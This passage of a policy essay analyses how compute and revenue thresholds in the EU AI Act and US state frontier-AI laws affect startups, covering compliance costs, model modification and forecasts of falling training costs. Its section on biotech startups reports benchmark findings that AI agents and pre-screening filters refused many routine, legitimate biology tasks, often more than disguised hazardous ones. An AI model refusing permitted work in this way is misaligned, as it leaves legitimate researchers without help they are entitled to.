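The systemic-risk duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order the provider to reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

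The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A company with €2 billion in turnover could be fined at most €60 million, or 3 percent, and a startup with €40 million could be fined at most €15 million, or 37.5 percent. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and the AI Office says it will act proportionately. Still, the EU's maximum is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, while California limits its fines to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

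It is hard to predict how often the Commission will use these powers on small firms. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought the AI Office's safety unit lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier, and wanted it to grow to 100 staff. An understaffed office might reasonably start with the biggest companies.

### Building on someone else's model

A startup can also take on duties by modifying a model that another company trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the startup becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the startup must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

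The startup described earlier, which adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 2 × 10^26, uses 1 percent of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. To reach that threshold, it would have to use about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which would cost more than $110 million at DeepSeek's prices.

The threshold is much lower if the startup can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train. For a systemic-risk model, the guidelines then set it at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is one-twentieth of the threshold in the example, and that much compute costs about $6 million. A startup planning a large modification therefore has reason to ask the original developer for the figure. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed that no modification at the time the Commission drafted the rule would have crossed even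 this lower threshold.

A startup that builds on a smaller model can become subject to the systemic-risk duties in two steps. If it adds more than 1.1 × 10^24 operations of training to DeepSeek-V3, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, with documentation duties limited to its own changes. The Commission's counting rules also include the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer starts from. Once the startup has added about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, the total reaches 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk seems to apply. At DeepSeek's prices, the added training would cost about $11 million, compared with $17 million to reach 10^25 from scratch.

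Further training on specialist biology could change what a model can do while using far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines allow for this in principle, since they tie the provider's duties to a significant change in "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" and treat the one-third figure as an indication. But the European Commission seems to intend the figure as the rule companies follow. Its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one-third of the original compute.

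The original provider therefore remains responsible for smaller changes. The guidelines justify the one-third cutoff by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger changes, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is a lot to expect when thousands of strangers can download the weights.

Another provision can apply to a startup that does no training. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and a startup builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission will treat the startup as the model's provider. For a model above 10^25, the startup would apparently owe all the systemic-risk duties without inside knowledge of the model. It can avoid this fairly easily by reading the licence and choosing another model.

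### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as a systemic-risk model, whatever the size of its developer. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must conclude, using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The model's autonomy and the tools it can use may be decisive, according to a Commission FAQ on AI agents.

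None of the three American state laws has a similar designation process. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. A startup knows its budget, so it can plan for a compute threshold, but designation would be much harder to plan for.

It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a small model that is dangerous only in biology. A general chatbot might match the leading models on biological questions but be mediocre at everything else. The Commission could argue that matching them in biology is enough for designation, and the provider could answer that the Act requires comparing whole models. The provider of a biological sequence model would have a stronger defence if the model isn't general-purpose.

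Because a provider below the threshold has no duty to test its model, the evidence for a designation would have to come from the Commission, the panel or outside researchers. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began a year later. The Commission's announcement of enforcement mentions no designations. Article 52(6) of the Act, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, whether designated or above the threshold.

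### The dispute over 10^25

The Code's chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement published with the final Code in July 2025, and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to consider a higher threshold, a quick way to contest the presumption, and tests that don't depend on compute. They also asked it to declare that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

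Their warning applies directly to small firms, because a detailed set of procedures may be reasonable for 15 rich companies but excessive for the fiftieth. But their last proposal has the same weakness as the rebuttal procedure, because help with a biological weapon can remain just as dangerous once models behind the frontier can also provide it.

Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France had already asked the Commission in January 2025 to update the threshold before the duties took effect that August. The Commission didn't update it in time. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticized the Act's reliance on a single number as a departure from technologically neutral regulation, which would apply the same rules whatever technique a developer used.

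The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026, despite requests from experts and EU governments. He described a choice between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. The Omnibus amendments that took effect on July 27 didn't suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

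Mistral, a French developer much smaller than its American rivals, is the kind of company that might benefit from a change in the EU rules. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists it with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as a company whose models the new rules affect, although the list covers ordinary general-purpose models as well as those with systemic risk. If Mistral trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, its size would not exempt it from the full set of EU duties, including the biological assessment, while California would impose no duties on it.

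If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Mistral could release that model without assessing its biological risk. Mistral could still follow the Code voluntarily, since the Commission lets providers without systemic-risk models sign up to those commitments. If it didn't, the Commission would have to designate the model before requiring an assessment, and would no longer receive the notification that might have prompted the Commission to examine the model.

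## Are exempt startups spared in practice?

Exempt startups seem to be spared so far, at least by the US state laws. A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under them, and there doesn't seem to be any study of whether they discourage people from starting AI companies. The best-documented burden falls on biotech startups that buy access to large models, because those models often refuse legitimate biological work. But AI companies had begun adding the safeguards behind these refusals before the state laws took effect, so the laws are at most part of the cause.

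### The moat argument

A regulatory moat is an advantage that established firms gain because rules burden newcomers proportionally more. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has argued for years that regulation creates such moats. Perault (2025) wrote for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, while a startup can't. He said in an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that some companies in the firm's portfolio may not even have a general counsel.

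The argument depends on fixed costs. A company has to read the act, write a safety framework and design the tests whether it has 30 employees or 30,000. If that work costs $1 million a year, it takes 10 percent of a company's revenue at $10 million a year and 0.001 percent at $100 billion.

Legislators have exempted smaller companies, but critics doubt that the exemptions will last. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote *More on SB 53* while the California bill was still before the legislature. He noted the bill's finding that models from smaller companies might one day need new legislation, and he advised exempt firms to plan as though the exemption will narrow or vanish. A startup that takes this advice pays some compliance costs before any law requires it to comply.

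In October 2025, while still at the White House, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming startups. The newsletter essay *The AI They Don't Want You to Have* makes a similar charge about biosecurity, claiming that Anthropic uses it to justify keeping its best models from small laboratories and entrepreneurs. But the essay is partisan, and it attacks one company's access policy without showing that the state laws have burdened anyone.

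*The Precautionary Empire*, by a16z, cites as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules in 2010. More than 1,000 small community banks have closed since then, while the largest banks have grown. But small banks had been closing and merging for decades before the act, so the count doesn't show how many closed because of the rules. The comparison is also weaker for laws that exempt small firms.

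### Who pays under the state laws

Anthropic's main reply is that the duties it supports fall on companies like itself. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. When Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Amodei also said that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or training costs.

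This is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 directly burdens small competitors, but a weaker one to the claim that Anthropic gives nothing up. Brookings notes that when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements largely matched what it already did, so the law may have required it to change little.

The late changes to the California and New York acts also made the exemptions more generous, contrary to the prediction that they will erode. Legislators could still tighten them after a serious incident.

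Andreessen Horowitz has a financial stake in this debate, and Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the firm's political spending simply promotes its investments. That doesn't make the firm's argument wrong, but its preferred exemption would cover far more than startups. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) asked legislators to use revenue instead of compute or training cost. California added a revenue test a few months later, but the firm still objected to SB 53, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

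How high the threshold is set may explain part of the disagreement. Appenzeller and Perault favoured, among other examples, a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to figures Kahn cites, so that threshold would have exempted Anthropic too.

### Estimates of the cost

The most detailed published estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, priced a draft of the EU Act that never became law. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 of documentation and quality management. Adding up its components gives these totals for each model:

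| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Compliance costs rise by only about 70 percent when compute increases a hundredfold, so smaller developers pay a larger share, as the moat argument predicts. But even a 1.34 percent share seems unlikely to stop anyone from building a model.

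The compliance shares look small partly because The Future Society included the purchase of chips and €41 million for a year's staff in total costs. A startup that rented chips at DeepSeek's reported price would spend about $17 million on 10^25 operations, and the same compliance work would add roughly 6 percent.

The EU Act fits the moat argument better than the state laws do, because it has no revenue exemption. For a startup with €40 million in revenue, €0.98 million is about 2.5 percent. A company that has just crossed California's $500 million revenue threshold would have to spend $12.5 million to reach the same share.

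Estimates of compliance costs under the EU's final rules are scarce. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code of Practice says only that dealing with systemic risks deserves a significant investment of time and resources. The article also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but for "high-risk" systems, which come under a different part of the Act.

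In the United States, the closest official figure is for a proposed federal rule that would have required quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters. The Commerce Department expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on it. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that, with 15 companies, each would spend 333 hours. Each would pay about $33,000 a year at roughly $100 an hour, the lawyers' wage used in a California estimate he discusses. Industry groups said the estimate of hours was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

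Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their estimates of first-year compliance work ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He considers compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" in general, and this wide range seems to support that.

None of these figures measures what the three state laws cost or how many startups they deter. Andreessen Horowitz itself complains in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state AI law's costs against its benefits. Perault said that in his academic work, before he joined the firm, the costs of regulation for startups were "always a theory". A useful study would be hard to do now because New York's and Illinois's duties haven't begun and very few startups are near 10^26 operations.

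### Contracts, investors and takeovers

An exempt startup could still bear costs if covered companies pass them on through contracts. The National Law Review, discussing the Illinois act, expects large AI vendors to revise their service agreements. It advises customers to ask for audit summaries, transparency reports and prompt notice of incidents. Tam also recommends reviewing contracts with AI developers.

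Most of these terms would help a startup that buys access to a model, because the supplier does the work and the startup gets the information. Other terms could burden the startup. A supplier with 72 hours to report an incident might require its customers to tell it about misuse within a day, so a small company would have to monitor its users. This effect is predicted but has not been documented.

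Chilson also worried that developers' contracts might forbid customers from modifying their models. The bill required a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, and he thought the original developer might be responsible for changes made by others. The final act places the duty on the developer that deploys the modified version, so this risk seems small, though a cautious supplier might restrict modifications anyway.

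Suppliers already impose some restrictions unrelated to these laws. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it limited the model's use for biological weapons work and for building competing language models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* that the first limit seemed well justified but the second was concerning. For a startup that wants to train its own model, the second limit is probably the bigger obstacle.

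Investors could also ask for more than the law requires. Brookings expects risk assessments to become normal in fundraising, procurement and acquisitions, leading startups to adopt them voluntarily. Some venture capitalists worry about the cost, while others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. The National Law Review suggests checking compliance before a deal, but only for potential frontier developers. Most startups could meet that check by stating that they have never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

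A takeover has a more definite effect on a startup with a frontier model because of the affiliate rule. A buyer that is already a large frontier developer can extend its existing framework to that model at a modest extra cost. A bank would have to write its first framework, so it might offer a little less for the startup.

### When the model refuses a biotech startup

Biotech startups mostly use AI models that other companies have trained, so a compute exemption for developers can't help them if their supplier blocks the work they want to do.

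LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* provides evidence that this happens. LatchBio and its partners wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that hid a biological hazard. They gave both sets to AI agents in 16 combinations of model and surrounding software. Depending on the combination, the agents refused 7 to 74 percent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent of the hazardous ones. In nearly every combination, they refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

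The main cause was automatic filters that inspect a request before the model reasons about it. With GPT-5.5, these filters stopped 40 percent of the routine tasks, or about 24 of the 61, while the model itself refused only 4 percent. Routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the experts had written the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. The filters may therefore block a startup working openly on a vaccine more often than someone who disguises a dangerous request.

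SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a more reassuring result. SecureBio's researchers asked 52 models 144 harmless biology questions, and almost every model answered almost every question. The most restrictive model still answered 75 percent.

Differences between the two tests probably explain much of the gap. SecureBio used written prompts, while LatchBio asked agents to carry out research tasks, which are closer to a biotech company's daily work. SecureBio also found that mistaken refusals clustered near the boundary with dangerous topics, where a vaccine company is likely to work. LatchBio serves biotech companies, so it has an interest in showing that filters obstruct them, but its results are too large to dismiss for that reason.

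OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In principle, legitimate companies can get access this way. But in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user on OpenAI's forum feared that the scheme would favour researchers at selected institutions over ordinary academics in countries such as Brazil. A researcher working on a Lassa fever vaccine in Nigeria described running into safeguards in *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*. Both accounts are anecdotes and neither comes from a startup, but a little-known new company could have the same difficulty.

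It is hard to say how much of this burden comes from the law. None of the state acts requires a company to refuse biological questions, but a large developer that puts filters or user checks in its published framework can't drop them without disclosing it. The EU's duty to reduce risk is a more direct reason to have them. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, calls it an open question whether the filters mainly prevent harm or impede research.

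A startup can often avoid the filters by switching to an open-weight model. SecureBio found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous prompts, and it estimates that these models are only about four months behind closed ones. This limits how much the filters hinder legitimate firms, but someone who wants to make a weapon can switch just as easily.

### Stopping short of a threshold

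The benefit to a company of stopping just below a threshold depends on which duties it would take on by crossing it. For a developer with little revenue, crossing 10^26 operations brings only the lighter duties. Chilson thought one of these, the whistleblower rules, could be expensive. He predicted that employees facing dismissal would use the rules to win court orders on weak evidence and block their dismissal for months. He cited no actual case because the bill hadn't yet passed, and the final act protects only staff who work on critical safety risks.

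A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would avoid heavier duties by staying below the threshold. Even so, if those duties cost it $2 million a year, that is far less than the $70 million to $170 million that 10^26 operations cost. A company planning to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations might cut the run by 5 percent, since it would lose almost no performance, but one planning to use 3 × 10^26 would have to give up two-thirds of its compute. The threshold is therefore likely to influence only training runs that would have ended close to it.

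Companies could instead divide the work. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* claims that any threshold is "made to be gamed", for example by outsourcing training costs, and Chilson expected large buyers to hand regulated work to exempt firms. Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in revenue pays a startup $170 million to train a model with 10^26 operations. If the startup does the training and the retailer doesn't control the startup, the startup is the frontier developer, and it avoids the heavier tier if its total revenue is $500 million or less. But the retailer's payment counts as revenue, so three such contracts in a year would put the startup over that limit.

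The revenue threshold creates a similar incentive to stay small. In a Lawfare interview, Perault agreed that startups may not want to grow past a threshold, and Chilson compared the effect to French rules that begin at 50 employees. The comparison is rather weak because a company with $500 million in revenue would have to turn away customers to save perhaps $2 million, or 0.4 percent of its revenue. A firm with 49 employees has far less money to spend on new duties.

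### Startups with very large budgets

Chilson also objected that the revenue test exempts firms for a reason unrelated to danger. "A 10^26‑FLOP model doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it," he wrote. He thought the risks were small and opposed the duties for companies of every size, but this point also holds for people who take the risks seriously.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, had advised against using training compute alone, partly because compute is a poor guide to how widely people will use a model. Adding a revenue threshold follows this advice only narrowly, because revenue gives some idea of a company's customers and its ability to pay for compliance, but not of whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

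Appenzeller and Perault object to the alternative, a test based on training cost, because that cost is hard to determine. Up to 90 percent of it may be spent before the final run, and different companies may pay for different stages. A law could avoid part of the problem by counting only the cost of the final run, at market prices, but it would then cover some startups that a revenue test would exempt.

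Reflection AI, an American startup backed by Nvidia, agreed to pay $150 million a month for computing through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes covering models whose fine-tuning uses more than 15 percent of the original compute. It argues that only large organizations could afford that much fine-tuning on a frontier model, because it would cost over $15 million, but Reflection agreed to pay about that much every three days.

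Reflection AI's first open-weight model, Beam, has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly the same as DeepSeek-V3. The company then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 newer processors. If each processor averaged 340 trillion operations a second, the rate implied by DeepSeek's figures, this stage would add about 8.6 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25.

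The estimate is rough, since the newer chips are faster but reinforcement learning often uses them less efficiently. If it is about right, Beam is above the EU's threshold and far below the American one. Reflection would then have the full biological misuse duties in the EU, if it offers the model there, and none under the state laws. Its report includes a section on biological weapons anyway. That fits Brookings' prediction that smaller developers will adopt the larger ones' practices, although Reflection may have had its own reasons.

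FutureSearch's *Reflection AI Forecast* reports that the company plans a larger model for early 2027. At DeepSeek's prices, 10^26 operations would cost slightly more than one month's payment under the computing contract. If training the new model takes more than 10^26 operations, Reflection's 2026 revenue, not its spending, will determine whether California requires it to publish a biological risk assessment.

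## As training gets cheaper, do startups cross the line or do capabilities fall below it?

Both happen, but capabilities fall below a fixed threshold much faster than startups reach it. A few rich startups, such as Reflection AI, can already pay for 10^26 operations, and cheaper chips will slowly let others do the same. Better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year on cautious estimates, and by a factor of ten or more on others. If legislators leave a threshold unchanged, each year it will cover more companies but also miss more models as capable as the first ones it covered.

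### The price of a threshold-sized run

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, slightly more than DeepSeek's figures imply, reaching 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million hours. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $140 million, and finishing it in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. A run at the EU's threshold costs a tenth as much, or about $14 million.

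Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent, so the cost of training depends on the ratio of rent to speed. A chip that did twice as much useful work for $3 an hour would cut the cost of 10^26 operations to about $104 million. At $4 an hour it would save no money, though the company would need only half as many chips.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) draws on a forecast in which chips become about 1.65 times as efficient each year. If chip rental prices stayed the same, which is optimistic, a 10^26 run would cost about $51 million after two years and $14 million after about four and a half. Cheaper hardware alone therefore won't bring many ordinary startups over the American threshold this decade. A startup is more likely to cross it by raising a great deal of money from investors.

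### Counting the models

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They first worked out how developers had divided training compute among models of different sizes, using 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Notable models include ones that are widely used, highly cited or expensive to train. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90 percent of training compute.

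They then projected the total compute available for AI, which in their central case grows by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the size of the largest training run. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

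| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The method's ranges contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted the method to data from the same years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers with a different method, which starts from investment in the largest computing clusters. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, the same figures that Crowell & Moring cite. For 2027, it projects about 10 in its slow scenario and about 80 in its fast one.

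The latest detailed count, from mid-2025, is at the low end of these forecasts. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The count of 33 was already just inside Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025, with half a year to go. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, half the level Sacks gives for leading models.

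Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Entries labeled "speculative" in Epoch AI's *AI Models* database may be 30 times too high or too low. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a model near a threshold is above or below it.

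According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it had found cheaper ways to improve performance. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25. If that is right, GPT-5's pre-training fell short of the American threshold, and only the further training that SB 53 also counts could have taken the model over it. Even a leading company's flagship model may be less far above the threshold than its reputation suggests.

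These forecasts count models rather than companies. The 33 models came from about a dozen developers, most of them very large, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance. But startups have already reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Inflection reported using that many for Inflection-2, and Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 used 2.1 × 10^25. The two developers with estimates above 10^26, xAI and Anthropic, are not small firms.

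### How quickly the compute requirement falls

If a capability first takes C0 operations to train, and better methods and data divide that requirement by g every year, then after t years it takes:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The requirement falls tenfold every 12 / log10(g) months. The table applies this rate to a capability that first took 10^26 operations. The last column uses the same $140 million price and ignores any fall in the cost of chips.

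| Yearly improvement (g) | Time until 10^25 is enough | Compute needed after two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 6x | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 10x | 12 months | 10^24 | $1.4 million |
| 16x | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 | $550,000 |
| 60x | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 |

Even at the slowest rate here, the compute needed for the capability falls far below the American threshold within two years, and the cost falls to what a well-funded startup can pay. At 6x, the compute falls below the EU's threshold too. Falling chip prices alone, at 1.65x a year, would take about 55 months to cut the price of a run tenfold. The costs in the lower rows, including the $39,000, cover only the final training run and exclude the staff, data and failed experiments that come before it.

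The rates in the table come from different people measuring different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, is at the high end. It gives 16x to 60x, depending on how the data are averaged, and an overall guess of 20x with an 80 percent range from 2x to 200x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that compares the published estimates, gives a best guess of 10x with an 80 percent range from 2x to 50x.

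### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap comes from the difference between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, given the growth in compute. Catching up can be faster because a follower knows the goal is reachable, can copy what the leader has published, and can use distillation.

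The catch-up rate matters more for biological misuse, because the worry is that an ability first seen in a large model will later appear in a small one. MIRI's figures measure this rate directly and include improvements made after pre-training. The commonly cited estimate of 3x a year is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. It is probably too low as a catch-up rate because it leaves out most of the gains from reasoning training, in which a model learns to work through a problem at length before answering.

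MIRI combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it drew a line through the models that each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The lines show the required compute falling by about 2x to about 30,000x a year, depending on the score level. The weighted average is 57x and the median is 16x. The median is more believable because extreme values like 30,000x can distort the average.

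A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that some early models, such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods, which made their successors look unusually efficient. The author repeated the analysis without those two models, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The commenter conceded that the objection was wrong but still thought the method unreliable, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But the commenter also agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up, and forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall in one year for a particular score level.

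The other methods also have problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also tries measuring the fall in compute directly. Its estimates range from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, but it calls the approach "quite unreliable" because the data are so limited. Statistical models make better use of limited data but need stronger assumptions. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* examines the assumption that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. The estimates are too low if developers with better methods also use more compute, and too high if they use less. Epoch AI acknowledges that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than one of its published estimates.

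*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more basic doubt by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations but 26 times at 3 × 10^16. An innovation like this helps developers more when they use more compute. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from bigger training runs that exploit a few old ideas, in which case a startup with a small budget would gain less than the headline rate suggests. The formula above leaves this out because it applies the same g at every scale.

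This is a good reason to distrust the highest estimates, but not a reason to expect small models to stop improving. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the conclusions about larger models are extrapolations, up to 10^23. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the recent progress. A small developer can benefit from cleaner or better-chosen training text without a huge cluster.

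These estimates use general benchmarks or a model's prediction error and don't measure help with biology, so g for biological assistance could be higher or lower. A model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts, which might make specialist knowledge harder to fit into a small model than skill at mathematics. But a developer can concentrate a small model's training on one subject. A rate of 3x seems a reasonable cautious assumption and 10x a reasonable central one, though both are very uncertain.

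Epoch AI's essay describes an extreme consequence of rapid progress. If methods spread easily, then soon after the best models can help novices develop biological weapons, "the novices will have enough compute to train these LLMs themselves". If training costs fell tenfold a year, a $140 million run would cost $14,000 after four years, so a novice might be able to afford the compute, but most people would still lack the skill to train a model. Novices are more likely to get such a model from a small company that trains it for ordinary commercial reasons and puts the weights online.

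### Compute spent when the model runs

A developer or user can also make a model more capable after training by using more compute on each answer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or it can produce many answers and let a person or program choose the best. This inference-time compute doesn't count towards the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the thresholds in the EU's Act and in President Biden's revoked executive order don't mention it. SB 53 doesn't count it either, because answering a question doesn't change the model.

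Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are an illustration, not an experimental result. If the saving were that large, it would have the same effect on the threshold as two years in which the training compute needed fell tenfold each year.

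This extra effort can cost a single user very little. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to generate each token, assuming two operations per active parameter. A thousand attempts at a question, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 7.4 × 10^18 operations, or roughly two millionths of the compute that DeepSeek used for pre-training. At the speed and rent assumed earlier, that would take one chip about five hours and cost about $10. The real cost would be higher because chips tend to work less efficiently when they generate text, but it would still be small. Someone with a single project can therefore afford to put this much effort into a question, even though a company that answers millions of questions a day can't do so for each one.

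Repeated attempts help most when the right answer is easy to recognise, as when a computer program can be run against tests. In biology, checking an answer often requires laboratory work, so a thousand plausible suggestions may help a novice little more than one would. Inference-time compute is therefore a smaller problem for biological misuse than for, say, hacking. Longer reasoning could still help a model avoid mistakes, however, so its training compute understates what a determined user can get from it.

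Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) points out that very heavy use of inference-time compute might need large clusters, which governments could monitor. That may be true of the most demanding uses, but such monitoring offers little protection if a few hours on a rented chip are enough.

### Catching up without overtaking

Startups can become more capable every year and remain just as far behind the leading companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to two effects of cheaper training. More developers can reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and each developer can get more from its budget (the performance effect). The companies with the most compute therefore use the same improvements to move further ahead.

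For most commercial purposes, a model's value depends on how it compares with its rivals, so customers lose interest in last year's best model when a better one arrives. But a biological capability stays dangerous when better models appear, which is also why the EU's rebuttal procedure is weak. By then, many more people can train or download a model with that capability, so the access effect matters most for this risk, even if no small firm ever catches the leaders.

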